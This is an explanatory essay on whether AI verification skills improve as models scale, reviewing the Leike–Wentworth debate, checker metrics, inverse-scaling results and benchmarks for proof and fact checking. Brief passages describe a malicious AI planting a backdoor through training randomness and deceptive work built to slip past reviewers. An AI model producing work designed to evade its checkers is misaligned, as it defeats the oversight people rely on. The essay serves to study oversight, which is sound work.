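# Which Verification Skills Do Not Improve as AI Models Scale, and What That Means for Oversight

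## The assumption that checking gets easier as models improve

Verification, or checking, means judging whether a piece of work is correct, as opposed to producing it. Referees verify when they review scientific papers, as do programmers when they review a colleague's code. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, now both produce work and check it. One model, the generator, writes an answer or a program, and another, the checker, judges whether it is correct. Developers use checkers to grade models in training and to review records of what AI agents have done.

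AI checkers matter for safety because models write far more than people can read, and people will understand less of it as the models become more capable. Plans for supervising such systems usually assume that checking work is easier than doing it, and that AI checkers improve as AI models in general improve. These assumptions are easily confused, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

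### Leike's argument and Wentworth's objection

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the first belief in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike's goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research, which is more modest than solving the whole problem at once. People could then spend their time evaluating the research instead of producing it. This saves effort only if alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

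Leike's case rests on many examples. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which implies that solutions to a large class of formal problems are quick to check and slow to find. (Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses Sudoku as an everyday example.) People can also tell who is winning a match without being able to play in it, and compare phones without being able to build one. Leike concedes that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate, but cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewing committees there agreed with each other on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers, even though a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review.

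That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted about one paper in four at random would already agree about 62% of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right, since two committees can miss the same flaw.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours, and cryptography depends on similar asymmetries. Two further caveats matter more for AI. First, work built to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. Second, a reviewer who is afraid to run a suspicious program loses the most useful evidence about it. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch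 might be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

Leike also does not expect unaided people to keep up. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) drew a chart on which AI progress brings harder and harder tasks within reach of AI, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate between models, try to close this gap by using AI to help people evaluate AI. Leike's example is a model that writes a whole code base with subtle bugs. A person reading alone will miss many of them, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which it fails, the person can confirm the bug quickly. The second belief matters here because the person's job stays easy only as long as the second model keeps finding the bugs.

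In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the premise that solutions are generally easy to verify. He thinks this belief underlies Paul Christiano's optimism about delegating alignment work to AI. Wentworth looks at the things in his house, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator, and argues that most of them would turn out, after enough research, to have flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. Because buyers do not notice these flaws, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects alignment research done by AI to have the same problem, with flaws where nobody thinks to look.

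Commenters fairly replied that the original claim only compared the difficulty of checking with the difficulty of building. Hidden faults in a refrigerator count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the faults. Some commenters also doubted that Wentworth had described Christiano's view correctly, and Christiano did not join the discussion.

Wentworth's answer, in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies most directly to AI checkers. Any product has some properties that are easy to verify and therefore easy to outsource, but these seldom include everything that matters. His example is a desk and screen that hold the neck at a bad angle. The user adjusts without noticing, the pain comes hours later, and the cause takes some work to find. For an AI system, one property that is both necessary for safety and hard to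 verify would be enough to block the delegation, however many others were easy to verify. A comment in the same thread makes a similar objection to the appeal to P and NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the intuition amounts to saying that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Leike's examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* include nutritional supplements, where buyers without a laboratory cannot tell what is in the pill and poor products flood the market. Leike treats this as the exception, while Wentworth treats it as the rule. In a similar dispute in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post, one commenter objects that evaluation has no advantage when the main danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure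 to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. The reply is that recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much easier in fields that rest on complicated judgments. *Can we safely automate alignment research* likewise argues that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. If so, no general principle will settle the matter, and it makes more sense to measure checking skills one at a time.

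Leike's later experience fits this reading. By the time he wrote *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he was more optimistic about alignment than ever because the behavior of current models had improved greatly. But he also reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult tasks with no clear test of success, even though his group's scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. The group does not really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has known answers do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods have nothing to improve.

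### Three questions in one

The belief that checkers improve as models do can mean at least three things:

1. Fixed errors: given one set of flawed and sound items that never changes, does a stronger checker find more of the flaws?
2. Relative speed: as models get better at both jobs, does checking improve faster than generating?
3. Moving errors: when the flawed items come from ever stronger generators, does the checker keep up?

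Improvement on a fixed set of errors is the easiest kind to show and the least useful to a supervisor. Suppose last year's checker found 60% of the bugs in an old collection of programs and this year's finds 80%. Meanwhile, the generators have also improved and no longer make most of those bugs. The new checker might find only half of the bugs they still make. There might be fewer bugs overall, but each one would be more likely to get through than the old bugs were last year, even though the checker really had improved on the fixed set.

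Researchers often compare how fast checking and generating improve by measuring the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's output improves when the model uses its own checks to filter or reweight it. This gap can shrink even as the model finds more of a fixed set of errors, because its first answers contain fewer mistakes to correct. Checking can also improve faster than generating within one model without helping a supervisor who is worried about the output of a different, stronger model, or about mistakes that the generator and checker share.

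Any such study needs items whose flaws the experimenter already knows. Leike recommends introducing a flaw into a copy of a real answer, then showing each evaluator either the original or the flawed copy at random. A member of his audience pointed out that evaluators might learn to recognise traces of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that such clues could be hard to remove. Planted flaws also work very well for studying fixed errors, but they may not resemble the mistakes that a strong generator makes unprompted, so they are less useful for studying moving errors.

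### How to score a checker

A checker that sorts work into flawed and sound can make two kinds of error, passing flawed work or flagging sound work, so measuring both takes two rates. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the checker flags. Some papers call this the true negative rate and others call it recall, which makes results awkward to compare. The acceptance rate, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of sound items that the checker passes. The false-alarm rate is one minus the acceptance rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection and acceptance rates. A checker that guesses, flags everything or flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

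Take 100 flawed items and 100 sound ones, and two invented checkers.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Sound items flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |
| Acceptance rate | 20% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57.5% | 70% |
| d-prime | 0.80 | 1.09 |

A flags nearly everything, so its flags carry little information, even though it detects far more flaws than B. The problem is worse when flaws are rare. Among 1,000 items of which 10 have a flaw, A would raise about 800 flags to catch nine or ten of them, and B would raise about 200 to catch six. If a study reported only that detection rose from 60% to 95% between a small model and a large one, a reader could not tell whether the large model was better at telling flawed items from sound ones or just flagged more items.

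The last row of the table, d-prime, is a measure from signal detection theory that tries to take this inclination out of the score. It assumes that the checker forms some degree of suspicion about each item and flags whatever lies above a cut-off. Suspicion follows one bell curve for the sound items and another, equally wide, for the flawed ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d-prime:

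d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. This gives 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 for A and 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 for B. A result of zero means the checker cannot tell the two kinds of item apart.

Balanced accuracy still partly depends on the cut-off for flagging an item, which d-prime is designed to separate from skill. Suppose B keeps the same skill but lowers its cut-off until it flags 80 of the sound items, as A does. It would then flag about 97 of the flawed ones, slightly more than A, and its balanced accuracy would drop from 70% to about 59%. On a graph of scores against model size, that drop would look like a loss of skill.

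Separation is how well a checker tells flawed work from sound work, regardless of how readily it objects. Common measures are d-prime, AUC and paired comparison. D-prime assumes bell curves that may fit the data poorly, and its formula breaks down when the share of flawed or sound items that the checker flags reaches 0% or 100%. AUC is the probability that the checker gives a randomly chosen flawed item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. It needs graded scores, but many checkers give only a verdict. In a paired comparison, the checker sees the flawed and sound versions together and picks the flawed one. This is easier than real reviewing, where the reviewer has no sound version for comparison.

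### Flat, inverse and U-shaped trends

Scale usually means the number of parameters in a model (the internal values that training adjusts) or the amount of computation used to train it. Most abilities improve with scale. Flat scaling means that performance on a task does not reliably improve as models get larger, newer or more capable, and inverse scaling means that it gets worse. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then recovers at larger scales. In inverted-U scaling, it improves and then declines.

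*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the main historical collection of such cases, which comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a prize. The winning tasks were easy for people. On each one, paid workers agreed with the answer key on at least 98% of the items they sampled. In Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous quotation with an unusual word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending instead. In NeQA, the entrants inserted "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. Small models scored about as well as guessing, while larger ones could answer the original questions but failed to account for the "not", so they scored worse than guessing.

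That explanation suggests that a still larger model might notice the "not" as well, and several of the trends did reverse. When another team ran the tasks on Google's PaLM models, performance began to rise again on 7 of the 11. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of those seven, including NeQA and Memo Trap, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 reversed more of the trends. On Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. On Memo Trap, however, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Performance on a task about resisting instructions hidden in the input followed an inverted U, with early gains that later disappeared. All these models are now several generations old, so the results should not be taken to describe current ones. They do show that a trend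 among smaller models can fail to predict even whether the next model will do better or worse.

One prize task, Modus Tollens, was itself a checking task in which the model reads two premises and a conclusion and says whether the conclusion is correct. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%, but GPT-4 almost completely reversed the drop. The conclusion was valid in every item, so the task measured only how often models accepted a conclusion. A model could get everything right or everything wrong just by habitually answering "Yes" or "No" to prompts of this type. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance probably explains the extreme scores. Without invalid arguments in the set, neither the drop nor the recovery shows whether the models' grasp of logic had changed.

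An inverse trend can also come from how models answer. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of 70 billion or more, by 28.4 percentage points on average. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, once with the ordinary prompt and once with a request to be brief. With the ordinary prompt, the small models scored 84.4% and the large ones 40.2%. When asked to be brief, the large models rose to 66.5% and the small ones fell by about three points, which reduced the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models moved ahead on the problems from two of the benchmarks, in mathematics and in science. On reading comprehension, the gap widened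 slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

Hakim's explanation is that large models elaborate too much and accumulate errors as they go. The scoring could also explain some of the effect. Every answer stopped at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and an answer counted as wrong if the software could not find a final choice in it. A long answer could therefore be marked wrong because it was cut off or misread, even if its reasoning contained no mistake. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the typical answer from the large models was only 197 tokens long and the software read 98.5% of a hand-checked sample correctly. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound, because the large models in this part of the study were more prone to over-elaboration than large models generally. Retesting problems picked for their lopsided results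 will also tend to shrink the gap anyway.

These were problems to solve rather than work to check, but the same caution applies to checking. A checker that writes a long review before its verdict may score differently from one that answers with a single word, for reasons that have little to do with skill, and this effect may depend on the size of the model.

Hakim's results also show why comparisons between unrelated models are weak evidence about scale. On the 115 problems, Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, scored between 78% and 85% depending on the benchmark, while a DeepSeek model with 67 billion scored between 8% and 35%. The DeepSeek model is more than seven times the size of the largest Gemma model, but the models also come from different companies and were trained on different data. In addition, the Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions, whereas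 Hakim lists the DeepSeek model as a base model, meaning it had no such training. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

Developers typically train all the sizes in a model family on similar data by similar methods, so a trend within one family is more likely to come from size. McKenzie and colleagues warn that ranking different families by training computation does not provide the same control, because families divide their computation differently between a bigger model and more data. Within the Qwen family, Hakim found accuracies of 62% to 83% for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 40% for the model with 32 billion. This is better evidence of an inverse trend than the contrast between Gemma and DeepSeek, but Hakim had selected the problems because they showed such a trend.

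Comparisons within a single model family can also mislead, because the family may include only three or four sizes, and fine-tuning after the main training can change how readily a model objects by a different amount at each size. Newer generations add another problem because a developer may change the data and methods along with the scale. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as its predecessors. To guard against the quirks of any one family, the organisers of the prize tested entries on several model series that contestants could not see. For most of the winning tasks, the trend held in the majority of those series.

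## Checking mathematics and recalled facts, where stronger models often do better

The assumption that stronger models are better checkers is most likely to hold in mathematics, because a proof sets out its reasoning for inspection and experts usually agree on whether a step is valid. Recalled facts, such as the score of a basketball game, also have definite answers, but a checker with no source to consult must rely on memory. Stronger models have mostly been better at checking both, though how much better depends on who wrote the work and how researchers measure performance.

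### What a model gains by checking its own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, expressed the generation-verification gap as a formula, where f is the generator, g is the checker whose scores decide which answers to discard, and J is average accuracy:

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

If 50% of the original answers are right, and 60% of those left after discarding some are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Discarding answers at random would give a gap of about zero. When a model checks itself, f and g are the same model.

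Since this gap can shrink just because a model's first answers improve, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

On a single question, a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 92% both count as a relative gap of 20%.

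The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then checked them. One method scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning and gave the answer a mark from 1 to 10. A third compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

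With written reasoning and marks, the relative gap on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining, the main stage of training. In the Qwen-2 family, it rose from 1.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 10.0% at 1.5 billion, 13.7% at 7 billion and 14.3% at 72 billion. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and was 2.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 72 billion.

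The trend also depended on the method. With one-word verdicts and one choice of cut-off, the relative gap in the Qwen-1.5 family was 16% at 7 billion parameters, −16% at 14 billion and 19% at 72 billion. The trend often disappeared in models trained further to follow instructions, the kind people use as checkers.

Song and colleagues concluded that small models cannot improve themselves this way, since their gaps were zero or negative under nearly all methods. The detailed results support this for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, but the smallest Qwen-2 model had a positive gap on GSM8K in seven of eight settings, as high as 4.6 points. Its gap was below one point whenever it had to write out its reasoning, so it would be safer to conclude that small models gain little from reasoned checks than that they gain nothing.

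Two other tasks gave less encouraging results. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, accuracy in the Qwen-2 family rose from 6.5% to 41.5% with size, but no model in the family gained as much as one percentage point by checking its own answers. Song and colleagues suggest that recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. The other task was four-by-four Sudoku. Checking a solution should in theory be much easier than finding one, but a model still has to apply the rules reliably to do it. Most models gained nothing on this task either. The exceptions were a few of the largest, such as Qwen-2 72B, which raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by checking its answers.

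These models are old and had only 512 tokens for each answer or check, so the results are most useful as a baseline. The clearest support for the assumption comes from an experiment that kept the generator fixed and changed only the checker. More capable checkers produced larger gaps, although more capable generators reduced them.

### Proofs by frontier models

GSM8K answers end in a number that a program can compare with the answer key. Proofs are harder to mark, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models at the time, to 80 recent competition problems. The models made the errors in these solutions themselves, rather than researchers planting them.

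The team hired 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, to judge every step. A typical solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and all the work took more than 500 hours. The annotators counted a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier incorrect step. They marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps as correct and the other 780 as incorrect.

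Pandit and colleagues then gave the solutions to 29 checkers. The table shows the results for some of these checkers, with d-prime calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Checker | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 84% | 13% | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 88% | 33% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 97% | 15% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93% | 38% | 1.16 |
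| Qwen3, 14 billion | 94% | 37% | 1.23 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 92% | 36% | 1.04 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 97% | 48% | 1.89 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 93% | 57% | 1.66 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 95% | 62% | 1.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 2.38 |

Weak checkers approved nearly everything. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the sound steps but also 86% of the flawed ones. GPT-5 detected more than five times as many flawed steps, while wrongly rejecting only 6% of the sound ones, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's d-prime, which measures how well a checker tells flawed steps from sound ones regardless of how readily it objects, was more than twice as high. Some of that difference probably comes from GPT-5 reasoning at length before answering, which GPT-4.1 does not do.

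Within Qwen2.5, detection fell by half between 14 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model also raised fewer false alarms and had a slightly higher d-prime, so the drop reflects greater leniency rather than inverse scaling in skill. The lack of improvement in Qwen3 from 8 to 32 billion parameters is harder to attribute to leniency, since neither detection nor d-prime rose. Small differences in the table mean little, however, because one early mistake can make many later steps in the same proof incorrect.

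Pandit and colleagues also compared their results with those on ProcessBench, an older benchmark that asks checkers to find the first incorrect step in a solution. Most of its problems have short answers, and its solutions come from weaker models. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance and detection rates, which is low if either rate is low. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3, a general model with 70 billion parameters, scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

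A checker's success on last year's errors may therefore not predict how well it will find this year's. But the two benchmarks also differ in problem difficulty and strictness of marking, so the drop can't be attributed to stronger generators alone. The score of 37.3 also isn't worse than guessing, because solutions averaged about nine steps and the checker had to name exactly the right one.

Many of the missed errors were incomplete arguments rather than plainly false ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that two polynomials can be equal at one point without being identical. A checker, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the problem.

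The three generators differed in how well they checked their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of its own flawed steps than of the other two models'. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so not every model was worst at catching its own. All three models caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily.

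Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps in each solution that the model had got right with the share that it later judged accurately. The second figure was nearly always higher, which they found somewhat encouraging. But the test is lenient. A checker that approved every step would be right about only the correct ones, so its score would equal the solver's even though it found no errors. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 98% of correct steps and detected 44% of errors. If half of the steps were correct, a checker with those rates would judge about 71% of steps accurately, well above the solver's 50%, while missing most of the errors.

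### Longer reasoning and better prompts

A checker's score also depends on how much it reasons. On Hard2Verify, raising the reasoning effort of the larger gpt-oss model from low to high increased the harmonic mean of its two rates from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller model improved from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick checks by the smaller model barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because proofs need to be checked one step after another. A majority vote also can't catch an error that most of the runs miss.

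*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on three sets of human-graded competition proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the small models' rate of missing flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The frontier models' advantage therefore came mostly from being better at telling flawed proofs from valid ones. They were also more consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly.

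Prompts mattered at least as much as model size. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checks reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27%, mainly because the model began rejecting sound proofs. Anyone who compared an older model under one prompt with a newer model under another could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a trend across models.

Naik and colleagues also looked at how one of the gpt-oss models missed errors. Sometimes it repeated the flawed argument and approved it. Sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and then approved the proof as if the argument had been there. They used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would prevent this, and found a set of 12 that together caught 137 of 140 errors. The strictest of the 12 caught only 108 by itself. One useful prompt used the model's tendency to fill gaps as a way to find them, by asking it to repair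 the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

With individual prompts from this set, the model flagged up to 37% of sound proofs, so it would be less useful as a practical checker than the 137 catches suggest. Naik and colleagues then searched for a second set of prompts that balanced the two kinds of error. They called the model 12 times for each proof and accepted the proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one benchmark from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. The small model apparently had much of the necessary skill but did not use it reliably. Larger models' apparent advantage in proof checking may come partly from doing the right check without special instructions.

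A reference solution can also remove that advantage. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap judges were as accurate as frontier ones when they had a correct solution to consult. The solution seems to leave the judge with less to work out for itself. This helps with grading exams or benchmarks, but not with checking a new theorem, because nobody has a reference solution for it.

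In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts still agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with them. The researchers planted errors in 48 solutions to six olympiad problems, each error designed to lower the mark by a set number of points out of seven. Two human graders gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more heavily, was 0.76. None of the 20 models tested reached that level. The test was small, and it measured how well models award partial credit, which takes more than noticing an error, so the result does not contradict the gains in detection on Hard2Verify.

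### Restructuring the proof

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, changed the proof instead of the checker. In their method, a model rewrites the proof as short modules in ordinary language. Each module states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and names any other modules it uses. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A final step combines the reports on the modules into a verdict, so a typo doesn't necessarily cause the whole proof to be rejected.

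One olympiad solution shows why this can help. An early proposition showed that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used the proposition as if it meant something much stronger, that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. In the rewritten proof, the proposition and the lemma appeared together in a short passage, and the checker found the mistake.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. They ran each check eight times and counted a step as flawed if any run flagged it. This rule finds more errors than a majority vote but also raises more false alarms. Both the ordinary check and the rewritten one found about 90% of the flawed steps, but rewriting reduced wrongly flagged steps per proof by 28%.

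Errors in research papers were harder to find. The team collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors, though rewriting found more than the ordinary check. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no disclosed error. Some of these may have been right, since authors do not know about every mistake in their papers. On a subset of 35 papers, rewriting improved the results of the nano, mini and full versions of GPT-5.4, so the extra structure was still useful with a more capable model.

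The team also used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run on the rewritten proofs, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary check. About three quarters of its objections were correct in both cases, so it did not find more errors just by objecting more. But the difference is only about three of the 24 errors.

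The model may change the argument while rewriting the proof. If it repairs a gap without flagging the change, the checker will examine a better proof than the one it was supposed to. Barkallah and colleagues added a stage that compares the two versions and corrects discrepancies, but that stage relies on the same kind of model.

The share of accepted proofs that are sound matters most to someone deciding which proofs to trust. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test built from research-level lemmas, experts reviewed 44 proofs that an AI judge had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model that wrote them. The judge may still have caught most of the flawed proofs, because the models proved only 7% to 12% of the lemmas, which means nearly all the proofs were flawed. When so few proofs are sound, even a checker with a high detection rate can accept too many flawed ones.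 For example, if 10 of 100 proofs are sound, a checker that accepts all 10 and detects 95% of the others will also accept four or five flawed proofs, so only about 69% of the proofs it accepts will be sound.

### What changes when a computer checks the proof

A proof written in Lean avoids most of these problems. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Every symbol has one precise meaning, and every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel applies the rules and accepts or rejects the proof. The verdict does not depend on a model's size, the wording of a prompt or how persuasive the argument sounds.

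Because Lean rejects bad proofs, a model can try thousands of them without misleading anyone, and the problem becomes one of search rather than judgment. Current models are already good at this search in some settings. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a test on ten theorems in which Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and several other models proved every theorem at each of five levels of reasoning effort. Two cheaper models, Haiku 5.5 and Luna, proved eight of the ten at low effort and all ten at medium. Ten theorems are too few to show much about harder proofs.

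Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement written without accounting for this may mean something different from the textbook version. Contradictory assumptions in a theorem are worse, since any conclusion follows from them. For software, a specification might require a sorting program to return a list in ascending order but not require the list to contain the original items. A program that always returned an empty list would meet that specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

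Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the whole proof, but it is a different task, because no formal rule can determine what somebody intended. Wentworth objects that the easily verified properties of a product seldom include everything that matters, and that objection applies here to the specification. Success at writing Lean proofs is therefore not evidence that a model would notice a missing requirement. Informal proofs have the same problem, and Barkallah and colleagues separately checked whether each research proof addressed the assigned problem at all.

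Lean is not yet practical for all of mathematics. Its libraries lack many of the definitions used in current research, and Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising research results can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. Outside mathematics and software, people often cannot state precisely what requirements good work must meet.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

Facts offer less to work through than proofs do. A model either has some trace of a fact from its training or it does not. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured recall with questions like "What is the capital of France?" To measure checking, they asked whether a proposed answer was correct, sometimes proposing the true answer and sometimes a plausible false one. If α is the share of proposals that are false, the checking score is:

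checking score = (1 − α) × acceptance rate + α × detection rate

With equal numbers of true and false proposals, this is balanced accuracy. The choice of false answers affects how hard the task is, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

Davidson and colleagues applied this to closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They tested three sizes of model from each of two families, with these average results at low reasoning effort:

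| Model | Recall | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Checking score | Raw gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 18 |

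Larger models were better at both recall and checking, but recall improved faster, so the raw gap (the checking score minus the recall score) shrank with size. The raw gap is a poor guide to skill here because guessing alone gives a checking score of 50% but a recall score close to zero. GPT-5.4 nano had the largest gap of all six models, even though it recalled nothing and checked less accurately than guessing would. Davidson and colleagues also define a corrected checking score, which subtracts the 50 points a model would get by always giving the same verdict. The GPT-5.4 models scored −11, 13 and 23 points on this measure, from smallest to largest.

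Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain over Gemini 3 Flash came mostly from objecting more readily. Detection rose by eight points, but acceptance fell by seven. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of size, because developers trained the smaller models partly on the outputs of larger ones.

More reasoning affected fact-checking differently from proof-checking. When GPT-5.4 mini went from low to medium reasoning effort, it accepted more true statements (91%, up from 71%) but detected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%). Its checking score rose by only four points, and its recall barely changed. The effect on the larger Gemini models was small. Longer reasoning can expose a bad step in a proof, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score.

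The advantage of checking over recall also depends on how much has been written about a fact. The researchers could not see the models' training data, so they estimated this roughly from each fact's subject and year. Models could neither recall nor recognise obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, but could do both for well-covered ones, such as recent stock index values. The advantage was greatest for facts in between. On NBA games from around 2013, for example, GPT-5.4 recalled the score about half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

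Davidson and colleagues found the same order of learning in experiments with 150 invented facts. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences containing the facts and tested them during training. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the larger ones generally learned faster. When the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher in the larger models.

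These results seem to conflict with Song's finding of no gap on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen those facts often enough for recall to catch up with recognition. Song and colleagues reported accuracies below 50% for every model, which seems to fit poorly with this explanation. It could still be right if each model had learned most of the facts either thoroughly or not at all.

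The difference in method may matter more. Song and colleagues had each model check its own answers, while the main tests in *The Future of Facts* used wrong answers that the researchers had chosen. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it finds most plausible, so they should be the hardest for it to reject. A model could therefore be useful for checking other people's claims but gain nothing from checking its own answers.

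Models also make errors when checking facts that change. When the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models began producing the new answer. But when checking answers, they still accepted the old one as well, because nothing in the training data indicated that it was now wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models made a similar mistake with the weekly US music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in the previous or following week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

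## Detecting wrong words in technical definitions and clinical notes

A single wrong word can make a technical sentence false while leaving it fluent. To catch the error, a checker has to know the subject, as it does with recalled facts, but it also has to read the words on the page instead of the ones it expects. Models readily object to wrong words, but many of them also object to correct ones. Most of the tests below therefore don't support the criticism, often made, that language models simply miss subtle shifts in technical meaning.

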